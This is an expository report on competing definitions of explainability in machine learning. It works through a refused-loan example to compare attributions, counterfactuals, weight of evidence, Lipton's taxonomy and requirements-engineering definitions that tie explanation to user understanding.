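# How explainability of machine learning predictions is defined: available evidence, understanding by users, and the two kinds of understanding

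## What is to be explained, and the words in dispute

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into how to show people why a machine learning model produces its outputs. A model is a trained system that turns an input into a prediction, which here means any output, such as a class, a score, a decision or a written answer. Training sets the model's internal numbers from examples, and a large model has so many of these numbers that even its builders cannot tell from them why a particular input led to a particular output. Vilone and Longo (2020) reviewed about 350 articles on the subject in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The earliest dealt with a program that helped doctors make diagnoses. Publications stayed sporadic through the 1970s and 1980s, and a recognised body of work formed only after 2010, as deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) spread.

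Researchers still disagree about what makes a prediction explainable. A small example is enough to show where their views divide.

### A refused loan

A lender uses a model with two inputs, the number of payments an applicant has missed and the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. The model computes a score,

z = −2 + 0.8 × missed payments + 1.5 × debt-to-income ratio,

and converts it into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^−z). The lender refuses the loan when this probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above zero. An applicant with 2 missed payments and a ratio of 0.6 gets z = −2 + 1.6 + 0.9 = 0.5, a probability of about 62%, and a refusal.

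If the applicant asks why, the lender could hand over any of four things:

- the formula, together with the 0.5 threshold;
- two numbers, +1.6 for the missed payments and +0.9 for the ratio;
- the information that with one missed payment the probability would have been about 43%, and the lender would have approved the loan;
- a plain sentence, such as "We refused your application because you have missed payments and your debts are high for your income."

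The formula is a global explanation because it covers every applicant the lender scores, while the other three are local because they concern only this refusal.

The pair +1.6 and +0.9 is an attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for its share in one prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods all describe a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. A feature's number is included only when the feature is present. For the applicant, the sum is −2 + 1.6 + 0.9.

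The attributions also depend on what "missing" means. The figures above take it to mean zero, as if the applicant were being compared with a person who has no missed payments and no debt. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, compares the applicant with the average instead. For a linear model with independent inputs, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the average applicant has missed one payment and has a ratio of 0.4. The shares become +0.8 and +0.3, the starting value becomes −0.6, and the total is still 0.5. If the average applicant had missed three payments, the same two missed payments would count in the applicant's favour, at −0.8. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions has three properties they consider desirable. But the proof assumes a rule for valuing the model's output when some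 features are missing, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of rule matters.

The third item on the list is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They also used a loan as an example, in which the lender refused a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same person at £45,000, with all other variables unchanged. Several counterfactuals can hold at once. The applicant with two missed payments would also have got the loan with a ratio of 0.26. Which of the two changes is smaller depends on how one weighs a missed payment against a ratio, and Wachter and colleagues leave that measure open. They often prefer a varied set of counterfactuals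 to the single nearest one, partly because people can change some facts and not others. The applicant, for example, cannot undo a missed payment but may be able to pay down debt.

The plain sentence is easy to follow and true, though incomplete. But a clerk could have written it without looking at the model, and the applicant has no way to tell whether one did.

With two inputs, a person can simply read the model. "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," Lundberg and Lee write. If the lender switches to a neural network with several hundred inputs, the lender could still print the network's formula, but the printout would run to many pages of numbers and few applicants would learn anything from it. An analyst can still produce attributions and counterfactuals by feeding the network altered applications and seeing how the output changes. LIME, a widely used method, does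 this systematically. It makes many altered versions of one input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, with the closest versions counting most. The attributions come from the linear model's weights. An explanation like this, produced for a model that is already trained, is called a post hoc explanation, to distinguish it from reading a simple model directly.

### Two questions about the refusal

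An applicant who has been sent the lender's formula has complete evidence about the refusal but may not know what e^−z means. Whether the lender has explained the refusal depends on the definition of explainability. Some definitions require only that the evidence be available, others require that someone understand it, and some require both. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, illustrate the difference between available evidence and understanding with decision trees, models that work as a chain of yes-or-no questions. People can follow a drawing of a small tree but get lost in a drawing of a large one, though the large drawing is just as complete. The plain sentence has the opposite problem, since every applicant understands it but it contains very little evidence.

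A separate question is whether the person should understand the model's behaviour, meaning how the output depends on the input, or the internal workings that produce the output. Sokol and Flach use the example of a light switch, where one person knows that flipping it turns on the bulb and another knows about the circuit, the current and the filament. Wachter and colleagues noted in 2017 that most of the literature used "explanation" for attempts to convey a model's internal logic, whereas a counterfactual describes how the decision depended on external facts. They argued that an applicant can contest a decision, or get a different outcome next time, without knowing the internal logic.

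In the two-input model the distinction hardly matters, because the formula that links input to output is also the calculation that the computer carries out. In a neural network, however, an analyst can establish that another missed payment raises the predicted risk without knowing which parts of the network are responsible.

### Words with several meanings

It is hard to look up how researchers define explainability because their main terms have no fixed meaning. Sokol and Flach list 17 terms, including *explainability*, *intelligibility*, *reason* and *cause*, that researchers often use interchangeably without defining them. They also collect circular definitions, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it."

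A survey in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that precise definitions are rare. A language model answered 20 fixed questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. A hand check of 25 answers found 88% agreement. The 12% disagreement rate is about as large as the share of papers with a formal definition, so the survey is better evidence that such papers are few than it is for an exact share.

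People who build explanations are no more united on what the words mean. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on systems that process text. Seven considered *explainability* and *interpretability* interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, and ten connected interpretability with its inner workings. At least two people must therefore have called the words interchangeable and still tied explainability specifically to outputs, so experienced people can hold both views at once. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common each usage is across the field.

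Where authors do separate the two words, they draw the line in different places. Suppose the lender advertises its model as "interpretable".

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) would take the claim to mean that the model is a glass box, whose decision process developers and domain experts can understand directly. It uses *explainable AI* for nearly the opposite, a second, approximate model or a measure of variable importance applied to a black box. Under these definitions, the lender's formula would be interpretable, and SHAP values for a neural network would be explainable AI.

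*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) also starts from the model, but it follows the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in defining interpretability as how well a given person can understand the decision process from the model alone. The formula might then be interpretable for a statistician and not for the applicant. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, applies "interpretability" to insights instead of the model. It defines explainability as providing insights that serve some need of an audience, and interpretability as the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience already knows. By that definition, the numbers +1.6 and +0.9 could themselves be interpretable, whatever model they came from. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) reviews other authors who treat explainability as the wider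 concept that contains interpretability.

*Transparency* is worse, because one of its meanings requires understanding and another requires only that information be available. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines a transparent model as understandable by itself. Sokol and Flach use the word for insight into a model, whether or not a person can understand it, and keep *explainability* for insight that leads to understanding. If an applicant receives the formula but cannot read it, the model is transparent to that applicant in Sokol and Flach's sense but opaque in the 2019 sense. A law or contract that required "transparency" without defining it would let the lender choose between these meanings.

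Even *explanation* is ambiguous, because in everyday use it can mean either the process of explaining or the output of that process. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) distinguishes the thing to be explained (the explanandum, here the refusal), the process of explaining it, and the output (the explanans, here the two numbers).

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability and others do not. *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability* compares existing definitions and concludes that the two concepts are overlapping regions of one larger space, and that they cannot be cleanly separated based on the literature, despite several proposals to settle the terms.

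### Lipton's division

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) concludes that the word "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas and is "not a monolithic concept". Papers at the time regularly declared a model interpretable without defining the term. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on the meaning but nobody had managed to write it down, or the term was ill-defined. To find out which, he examined why researchers wanted interpretability. Some wanted grounds for trust, while others wanted clues about cause and effect, confidence that a model would work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness. One model can serve some of these aims and fail others. For instance, a police force might rightly trust a crime forecast to be accurate but have no assurance that it accounts for racial bias in the training data.

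He sorted the ideas into two groups. Transparency, in his sense, concerns how the model works, and he divided it into three forms.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. It requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan formula meets this requirement easily because it involves only two multiplications, two additions and a comparison with zero. A linear formula with 400 inputs would take too long. Experimenters have since measured simulatability by testing how well people can predict a model's output on inputs they have not seen it handle.

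Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. For example, 0.8 can be read as the amount that each missed payment adds to the score. Even a short formula lacks this property if its inputs are anonymised. Lipton adds that such readings are fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

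Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for modern deep networks. Such a guarantee matters to an engineer who must retrain the model on new data, but it would not help the refused applicant understand the decision.

Lipton's other group is post hoc interpretability, which covers useful information that people extract from a trained model, often without learning how it works. It includes verbal explanations, visualisations, local explanations such as LIME's, and explanations by example, where the lender would point to earlier applicants whom the model represents as similar. He also places human beings in this group. Brains have none of the three forms of transparency, but people can give reasons for their decisions, even though those reasons may come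 from a different process than the decisions did. Some authors call human decision-makers interpretable on that basis.

Under this division, linear models are not always more interpretable than neural networks, contrary to a common belief. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, the kind of model in the loan example. Lipton grants that linear models have an advantage in algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have very many inputs and decomposability when those inputs are heavily engineered. A compact neural network can then be more transparent. Lipton is also wary of post hoc explanations, because a developer who tunes them to satisfy users may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are plausible but misleading.

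His two groups correspond fairly well to the distinction between a model's workings and its behaviour. They correspond less well to the distinction between available evidence and users' understanding, because simulatability presupposes a human reader, while algorithmic transparency requires only a proof. He advised anyone who claims interpretability to settle on a specific definition first.

From here on, this report uses *explainability* only as the general name for the property in dispute, and uses narrower terms for the definitions. *Evidence* means information from the model, its input and its output that bears on why the model produced that output. This excludes default records of similar borrowers, which would be evidence that the prediction is correct. *Availability* means that someone receives the evidence or can obtain it, and *understandability* means that the intended person can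 understand the explanation. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. *Functional understanding* is knowledge of how outputs depend on inputs, and *mechanistic understanding* is knowledge of which internal parts produce an output and how they work together. *Simulatability*, as the experimenters use it, is a person's success at predicting the model's outputs. The report uses *interpretability* and *transparency* only where an author, a law or the name of a method does.

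## Explanation as evidence made available

On one view, an explanation is information about a decision that someone gives to the person affected or keeps where others can inspect it, whether or not anyone reads it. A lender that sends a refused applicant the numbers +1.6 and +0.9 would have explained the refusal, even if the applicant throws the letter away. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a requirement of this kind in its principles for explainable AI, along with others that go further.

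### Features that contributed to the decision

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an explanation as the collection of features from an interpretable domain that contributed to the decision in a given example. An interpretable domain is one that people can make sense of, and interpretation means mapping an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into such a domain. Images and texts are interpretable because a person can look at a picture or read a sentence, but the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a network are not, nor are undocumented input features.

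In one of their examples, a network labels a photograph "boat". The label comes from a single number in the network's last layer, from which a person can learn nothing about the photograph. The explanation is a heatmap that colours the most relevant pixels red. For text, it could be a passage with the relevant words highlighted. For the refused loan, it would be the missed payments and the debt-to-income ratio, which anyone can recognise as facts about the applicant. If the lender had bought its data as 200 unlabelled columns, a list of the columns that contributed would not count as an explanation.

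This definition requires that people in general can make sense of the domain, but it doesn't require anyone to show that a particular person understood a particular heatmap. It also doesn't cover how the features combined or what would have changed the result, so strictly speaking, a counterfactual is not an explanation. It leaves out the network's inner workings because Montavon and colleagues aim only at functional understanding.

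The definition also leaves the meaning of "contributed" to the method. Sensitivity analysis scores a feature by the square of the rate at which the output changes with it. For the loan score, this gives 0.8² = 0.64 for missed payments and 1.5² = 2.25 for the ratio, so the ratio ranks first. Decomposition divides the score itself into shares, which gives 1.6 for missed payments and 0.9 for the ratio, so missed payments rank first. Montavon and colleagues point out that the two methods explain different things. For a picture of a car, sensitivity analysis shows what would make it more or less a car, while decomposition shows what makes it a car. Two lenders using different methods could therefore satisfy the definition and rank the same applicant's features in opposite orders.

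Medical researchers have also adopted this definition. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* uses a close variant for a clinical tool and associates explainability with transparency and traceability. Its evaluation treats how easily clinicians interpret the output as separate from explainability, which is consistent with the definition.

### Why availability might be enough

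An inspector can check whether explanations are available without testing anyone's understanding. To find out whether a lender explains its refusals, the inspector can pull a hundred files and look for the attributions. The inspector can also catch some errors by checking the arithmetic. When a method divides an output into shares, the shares must add up to the output, so for the refused applicant, −2 + 1.6 + 0.9 must equal 0.5. In relevance propagation, this holds at every layer of the network. Montavon and colleagues compare it to electric current, which splits at each junction with none lost. A wrong total reveals a mistake, though the shares can still be wrong when the total is correct.

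Whether evidence is available also doesn't depend on who reads it. If explaining required understanding, the same letter might explain a refusal to an applicant who is a statistician but not to one who isn't. The lender would have to find out what each applicant knows to tell whether it had met its obligation. If the lender only has to provide the evidence, the same requirement applies to every applicant, and the lender can tell in advance what to provide.

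The strongest argument, though, is that experts can use the evidence on behalf of people who cannot. Few shareholders can read a company's accounts, but publishing the accounts still protects them because analysts read them. Montavon and colleagues describe such a check on image models, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance scores inside the box around the object and compared the sum with the total for the rest of the picture. Suppose the score for "boat" is 10, of which 3 falls on the boat and 7 on the water. The network has then largely learned to recognise water, and people who rely on it benefit from this discovery even if they never see a heatmap.

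Some faults are visible only to an auditor. An expert who collects the attributions from 10,000 refusals may find that the applicant's postcode accounts for most of them. No applicant could discover that from a single letter, however well they understood it. But this argument depends on who receives the evidence. If the lender sends each applicant a letter and keeps no copies, auditors won't have the evidence, even though the applicants do.

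### Evidence about the model and evidence about the world

An applicant who asks why the lender refused the loan may be asking what in the model led to the refusal, or what reason there is to think the applicant would default. Answers to both questions are called evidence. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, separates them with the example of a doctor who uses a diagnostic system and has to make one judgement about the system and another about the patient.

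| | Judging the system | Judging the patient |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | The system's diagnosis | The patient's symptoms |
| Hypotheses | Ways the system may have reached it | Conditions the patient may have |
| Evidence | Information about the model | Findings for or against each condition |
| Judgement | What caused the diagnosis | How likely each condition is |

Good evidence of why a model made a prediction can be poor evidence that the prediction is correct. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, recall an image model that learned to detect huskies by the snow around them. A heatmap that highlights the snow is excellent evidence of why the model answered "husky", but very poor evidence that the dog is a husky.

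Statisticians have long had a measure for evidence that a claim is correct. The weight of evidence goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, and I. J. Good popularised it in the twentieth century. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, brought it into machine learning. For a hypothesis h and a fact e, the weight is

log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)],

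the logarithm of how many times more likely the fact is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Adding the weight to the logarithm of the prior odds (the odds before anyone looks at the fact) gives the logarithm of the new odds.

Suppose 10% of borrowers default and a missed payment is three times as likely among defaulters as among other borrowers. The prior odds of default are 1 to 9. A missed payment multiplies these odds by 3, giving 3 to 9, or a 25% probability of default. In natural log odds, this update is −2.20 + 1.10 = −1.10.

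Each additional fact adds another weight. If a steady job is half as likely among defaulters as among borrowers who repay, its weight is −0.69, the odds fall to 1 to 6, and the probability drops to about 14%. This calculation assumes that a steady job is equally informative whether or not the borrower has missed a payment. If it isn't, the analyst has to calculate the job's weight using only borrowers who have missed a payment.

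One advantage of the method is that it separates the base rate from the facts of the case. The same missed payment, with the same weight of 1.10, would move a 50% prior to 75%. People tend to neglect base rates, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues saw this when they interviewed ten machine learning practitioners who tried their tool. Seven struggled with prior probabilities during the tutorial, although participants later managed to answer questions for which the priors mattered. Two gave wrong answers because they mistook a negative weight for a negative feature value. With only ten participants, the interviews cannot show how common these confusions are.

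The same formula can also yield evidence about the model. Calculating the weights requires knowing how often each fact occurs under each hypothesis, and a complex model usually does not supply those figures. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose estimating them from the model's predictions instead of from true outcomes. The hypothesis h then changes from "this person will default" to "the model classes this person as a defaulter". Missed payments might be three times as common among real defaulters, which gives a weight of 1.10 as evidence that a person will default. If they are nine times as common among the people the model classes as defaulters, the weight becomes 2.20, but it now describes how the model sorts people. A lender who showed applicants the 2.20 as proof of their risk would overstate that risk.

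### Evidence for and against each option

Miller proposes that decision-support systems should mainly provide evidence about the world. He asks readers to imagine two friends who give advice. Bluster always says which decision is right and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the points for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. In a survey during one of his talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But he argues that most explainable AI behaves like Bluster, because it gives a recommendation and then justifies it.

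He calls his alternative evaluative AI. The system need not recommend anything. It may narrow down the options, and the person chooses which to examine. In his example, a doctor has a picture of a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system highlights three as likely, including basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma and learns that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour of it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a public software package that does this for images, using weight of evidence as its measure, and demonstrates it on skin cancer.

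Evidence against an option matters most to Miller's argument. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. An explanation that defends a recommendation provides little of that evidence.

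*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers picked the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it, another saw the same weights without the prediction, and a third saw the weights for all three prices, also without the prediction. The Brier score in the table measures how far people's stated confidence was from the truth, and lower is better.

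| What participants saw | Brier score | Sided with the model when it was wrong | Departed from the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its weights | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| Weights only, prediction hidden | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Weights for all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

Most of the fall in over-reliance seems to come from hiding the prediction, since the two groups that did not see it chose the model's answer about equally often when it was wrong. Seeing weights for every price appears to have helped people recognise when the model was right. The gain in the Brier score is small, and the model was wrong so often that the test favoured methods that make people sceptical. If the same rates held for a model that was right nine times out of ten, people who saw its predictions would make between 23 and 26 mistakes per 100 houses, and people who saw the weights for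 all three prices would make at least 27. The participants were also laypeople, whereas Miller mainly has expert decision-makers in mind.

An example from Le and colleagues shows why the two kinds of evidence need separate names. They repeated the task with 95 other people, who also wrote down their reasons. For one house, every weight favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw the weights for all three prices chose medium, but the price was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. It described the model accurately, because the weights came from the probabilities the model used, but it was misleading as evidence about the house.

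Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. He recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely and leave time to think. It could suit a loan officer considering a large business loan. A lender that scores thousands of applications a day has nobody to weigh the options, but the applicants it refuses still need evidence about the model.

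### From evidence to explanation, step by step

Rizzo and colleagues' framework specifies what has to happen before evidence about a model becomes an explanation. They treat a model M as a chain of steps that transforms an input x into a prediction ŷ. In a neural network, the steps could be its layers.

The process starts with an extractor, written ξ, which is any method that draws information from the model, the input, the prediction or a combination of them. Its product is the evidence:

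e = ξ(x, ŷ, M).

For the refused loan, the extractor multiplies each weight in the formula by the applicant's corresponding value, which gives e as the pair +1.6 and +0.9. For a neural network, the extractor might calculate how sensitive the output is to each input.

Someone then has to supply an interpretation, written g, which gives the evidence a meaning. The explanation E is the result:

E = g(e, x, ŷ, M).

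In the loan example, g could be the statement "each number is the amount this feature added to the score, compared with a value of zero". Applying it to the pair gives "two missed payments added 1.6 to your score and your debts added 0.9". An explanation of the whole model leaves out the particular input and prediction, so E = g(e, M). Either kind of explanation must answer a "why" question from the user, and it reaches the user through an interface such as a chart or a letter. An "interpretation" here is a hypothesis about what the evidence does in the model, and it can be wrong. Montavon and colleagues used the word to mean translating a concept into readable terms.

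Rizzo and colleagues measure the evidence and the interpretation separately. The explanatory potential of the evidence, ε, is how much of the model it bears on. An analyst can count the steps it touches or estimate how much of each step it covers. The weights of a linear model have the highest possible potential because they describe the model fully. The faithfulness of the interpretation, φ, is how accurately it describes what the model does at a given step. As one possible score for the whole explanation, they suggest multiplying the two at each step and adding up the results:

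Φ = Σ ε_i φ_i.

Suppose a network has three steps, and the evidence covers half of the first step, a fifth of the second and none of the third. If the interpretation is 0.8 faithful to the first step and 0.5 faithful to the second, then Φ = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.5. If the interpretation is entirely wrong, every φ is zero, so Φ is zero too, however much evidence there is.

However, the sum can rank a less accurate explanation higher because it covers more. A printout of all the network's parameters covers every step completely, so each ε is 1. If its interpretation is only 0.2 faithful at each step, the printout still scores 0.6, more than the narrower but far more accurate explanation. Dividing each score by the total potential would put the more accurate explanation ahead, at about 0.71 to 0.2, but the scores would no longer reward coverage.

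It is also unclear how to compare ε across methods. For SHAP, Rizzo and colleagues suggest dividing the number of predictions the method used by the number of possible inputs near x. They acknowledge that there may be infinitely many such inputs, in which case any finite sample would have a potential of zero. They offer the formula as an example, and it is more useful as a reminder that evidence and interpretation can fail separately than as a way to grade explanations.

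### Attention weights as evidence

Attention, a component of most modern language models, shows how they can fail separately. In the simplified version that Rizzo and colleagues describe, the model encodes each word of a text as numbers and gives it a weight. It adds up the encoded words in proportion to their weights and decodes the sum into an output. The extractor reads off the weights, so e is one number per word. The explanatory potential is the attention layer's share of the model's parameters, so a layer with 4 million of a model's 100 million parameters has a potential of 0.04.

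Researchers commonly interpret a word's weight as its importance to the output. Suppose a model classifies restaurant reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and for one review it gives "slow" a weight of 0.6 and "superb" a weight of 0.1. On the common interpretation, "slow" mattered most. For simplicity, let each encoded word be a single number, −0.5 for "slow", +5 for "superb" and zero for the other words. Multiplied by their weights, "slow" contributes −0.3 and "superb" contributes +0.5. The total is positive, so the model classes the review as favourable, and "superb" had the larger effect despite its smaller weight.

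The extractor is correct here because it returns exactly the weights the model used. The error is in g, which leaves out the encoded values that the weights multiply. Rizzo and colleagues consider the common interpretation plausible but disproved by published experiments, and they think the role of attention in explanations is still unclear.

### Numbers without a caption

Rizzo and colleagues write that evidence "has no inherent meaning" until someone interprets it. If so, a lender that provides only evidence has not yet explained anything, which calls into question the idea that an explanation is an object.

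Even a statistician who receives only the two attributions for the refused loan cannot tell whether the lender used zero or an average applicant as the comparison, and the attributions depend on that choice. Similarly, in the house-price experiment, participants who saw weights without learning which price they referred to often ignored them and relied on what they knew about the houses. Le and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to interpret evidence when they could not see what it was evidence for.

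Someone who defends availability can reply that the interpretation can be made available too. The lender could add a caption stating the method, the comparison and the quantity that the numbers add up to. An inspector can check for the caption, as for the numbers, without testing anyone's understanding. Montavon and colleagues already require part of this, because the features they require come from an interpretable domain and so have labels that people recognise.

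The defender can add that evidence is worth keeping even when someone has misinterpreted it. Researchers showed that attention weights do not measure importance, and they could do so only because they had the weights to test. If a lender gives only a written explanation without the evidence behind it, nobody can correct that explanation later.

The framework partly supports this division of labour. Rizzo and colleagues describe the evidence as belonging to the model and the interpretation as belonging to the people who use it. They also hold the developers of post hoc tools responsible for representing the model accurately. A lender could then be responsible for its numbers and captions, while readers would be responsible for the conclusions they draw.

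The reply saves the view but creates a new problem, because a caption can be false. A letter that lists attention weights under the caption "importance of each word" contains real evidence and a clear interpretation. It would satisfy an inspector who checks only that both are there, even if the caption is false. To reject it, the inspector would have to compare the caption with the model, and so require faithfulness as well as availability. The refused applicant has a captioned letter but would still need to find an expert who could use it on their behalf.

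## Explanation as something a person understands

Many researchers hold that a letter explains nothing to an applicant who cannot understand it, however complete its numbers and captions are. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles on search engines, recommenders and similar systems, describes why this view has become more common. Early researchers seldom involved people when they evaluated explanation methods, and users later could not understand the explanations well enough to use them.

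### Definitions that mention the reader

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They don't specify which human, so a letter explaining a prediction in ordinary English could meet their definition even if the applicant who receives it reads only Polish.

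In a 2019 paper on explanation in the social sciences, Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Interpretability therefore depends on the observer, and the lender's statistician and the applicant can both understand the same refusal to different degrees. They have to understand its cause, so a letter that leaves out what led the model to refuse isn't enough, even if the applicant follows every word.

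Arrieta and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, start from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. When that "someone" is a model, this definition leaves open which details are needed and whether they have made anything clear. Both depend on the audience, so their own definition begins with "Given an audience" and says that an explainable AI produces details or reasons "to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

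The word "to" leaves some doubt about how much they require. A lender that tries to be clear and fails still meets the definition if "to" states a purpose, but not if it states a result.

### The definition from requirements engineering

Requirements engineers, who work out what software must do before anyone builds it, need a definition of explainability they can write into a specification. They treat explainability as a quality of the whole system, like security or ease of use. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) collected definitions from 229 papers and discussed them with six philosophers and psychologists. Their resulting definition has a variable for everything that differed between the papers. A system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A in a context C, if and only if there is an explainer E who, by giving information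 I, enables A to understand X in C.

For the refused loan, the variables could be:

- S, the system: the lender's model;
- X, the aspect: why the model refused this application;
- A, the addressee: the applicant;
- C, the context: reading a letter at home, without help;
- E, the explainer: the software that writes the lender's letters;
- I, the information: what the letter says.

Changing any one of these can change whether the model counts as explainable. It may be explainable to an auditor but not to the applicant, or to the applicant over a long phone call but not in a short letter. Chazette and colleagues found papers in which X was a system's reasoning, the relationship between its inputs and outputs, its parameters, or its intention. An applicant might understand why the model refused the loan without understanding how training produced the weight of 0.8.

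Someone or something other than the model can give the explanation. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, give the example of a manual, in which engineers explain what a product can do. But they require that someone or something be able to produce the explanation, not just that one could exist in theory.

### Making, enabling and contributing

Bohlender and Köhl also distinguish information from its presentation. In their example, a car's navigation system leaves the motorway and rejoins it at the next junction, and the driver wonders why. The system had received a radio message about an accident on the stretch it avoided. An engineer who reads this message in the system's log will understand the detour, but an average driver won't. A symbol on the map at the accident site may be enough for the driver. If having the evidence were enough for an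 explanation, the log would have explained the detour to both. For Bohlender and Köhl, the log is an explanation for engineers only, because a representation explains something to a group when processing it makes any representative member of the group understand.

*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) added the context to this definition. Later researchers kept most of its structure but changed the verb. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) shows this by setting four definitions of an explanation side by side. One is the 2019 definition, and the others come from Bersani and colleagues, Schwammberger and colleagues, and Chazette's 2023 doctoral thesis. The table below also includes the 2021 definition of an explainable system.

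| Definition | What the information does | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | Makes them understand | Any representative of a group |
| Chazette and colleagues | Enables them to understand | An addressee |
| Schwammberger and colleagues | Makes the matter understandable, for a stated goal | A group |
| Bersani and colleagues | Makes the matter interpretable | A group |
| Chazette's thesis | Contributes to their understanding | An addressee |

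Whether a letter counts as an explanation can depend on which of these verbs the definition uses. Suppose the lender writes, "Two missed payments added 1.6 to your score, and your debts added 0.9." The applicant learns that both facts counted against them and that the missed payments counted for more. This contributes to the applicant's understanding, so the letter is an explanation in the sense of Chazette's thesis. If X is why the model refused the loan, the letter isn't an explanation in Köhl's sense, because it leaves out the starting value of −2 and the cut-off at zero. Without them, no reader could work out from the letter why these additions led to a refusal.

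A longer letter could give both figures and add that the debts count for 1.5 times the debt-to-income ratio. An applicant comfortable with arithmetic could then work out how low the ratio would have had to be. If typical applicants can do that calculation, the longer letter meets both definitions.

A letter can also count as an explanation under Köhl's definition but not under the one in Chazette's thesis. Suppose typical applicants can follow the longer letter, but one applicant gets nothing from it. The letter still meets Köhl's definition, because only representative members of the group have to understand. For this applicant, it doesn't meet the definition in Chazette's thesis, because it hasn't contributed to the understanding of the person it was meant for.

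### Able to understand and did understand

An applicant may also leave the longer letter unopened. It is still an explanation under Köhl's definition, because "makes" describes what happens when someone processes the information, and reading the letter would produce understanding. This holds even though "makes" sounds like the strictest verb in the table. The unopened letter also counts under Chazette's "enables". "Contributes" is less clear, since an unread letter has contributed nothing so far but would contribute if read.

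None of these definitions therefore explicitly requires that the actual applicant understood. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) separates explainability from the act of explaining by defining it as the potential of information to be used for explaining. If explaining is an act that has to satisfy someone's needs, a lender can own an explainable model and never explain a refusal to anyone. Bohlender and Köhl anticipated the objection that a system should also produce its explanations when people ask for them, but they left this requirement out of their definition and planned to deal with it later by adding contexts.

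Requiring that applicants actually understand the explanation would close the gap, but it would also make the lender responsible for whether they open their post. Requiring the lender to enable understanding is fairer to the lender and still demands more than availability, because the lender has to write something the applicant could follow.

Leue and colleagues chose the word "contributes" for their own definition. They argue that one piece of information seldom settles a person's question and that people usually reach understanding through several exchanges. The applicant might understand the refusal only after reading the short letter and phoning the lender to ask about the cut-off. The letter still seems to have helped explain the refusal.

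The verb "contribute" excludes very little, since "A computer scored your application" also contributes something. Leue and colleagues later tighten the definition by requiring that the information be provably correct and contribute *measurably*. To show a measurable contribution, the lender would have to find some difference, even a small one, between people who had read the letter and people who had not. Leue and colleagues support this revision with two invented traffic-control scenarios rather than tests on users, so it is a proposal about what a standard should demand.

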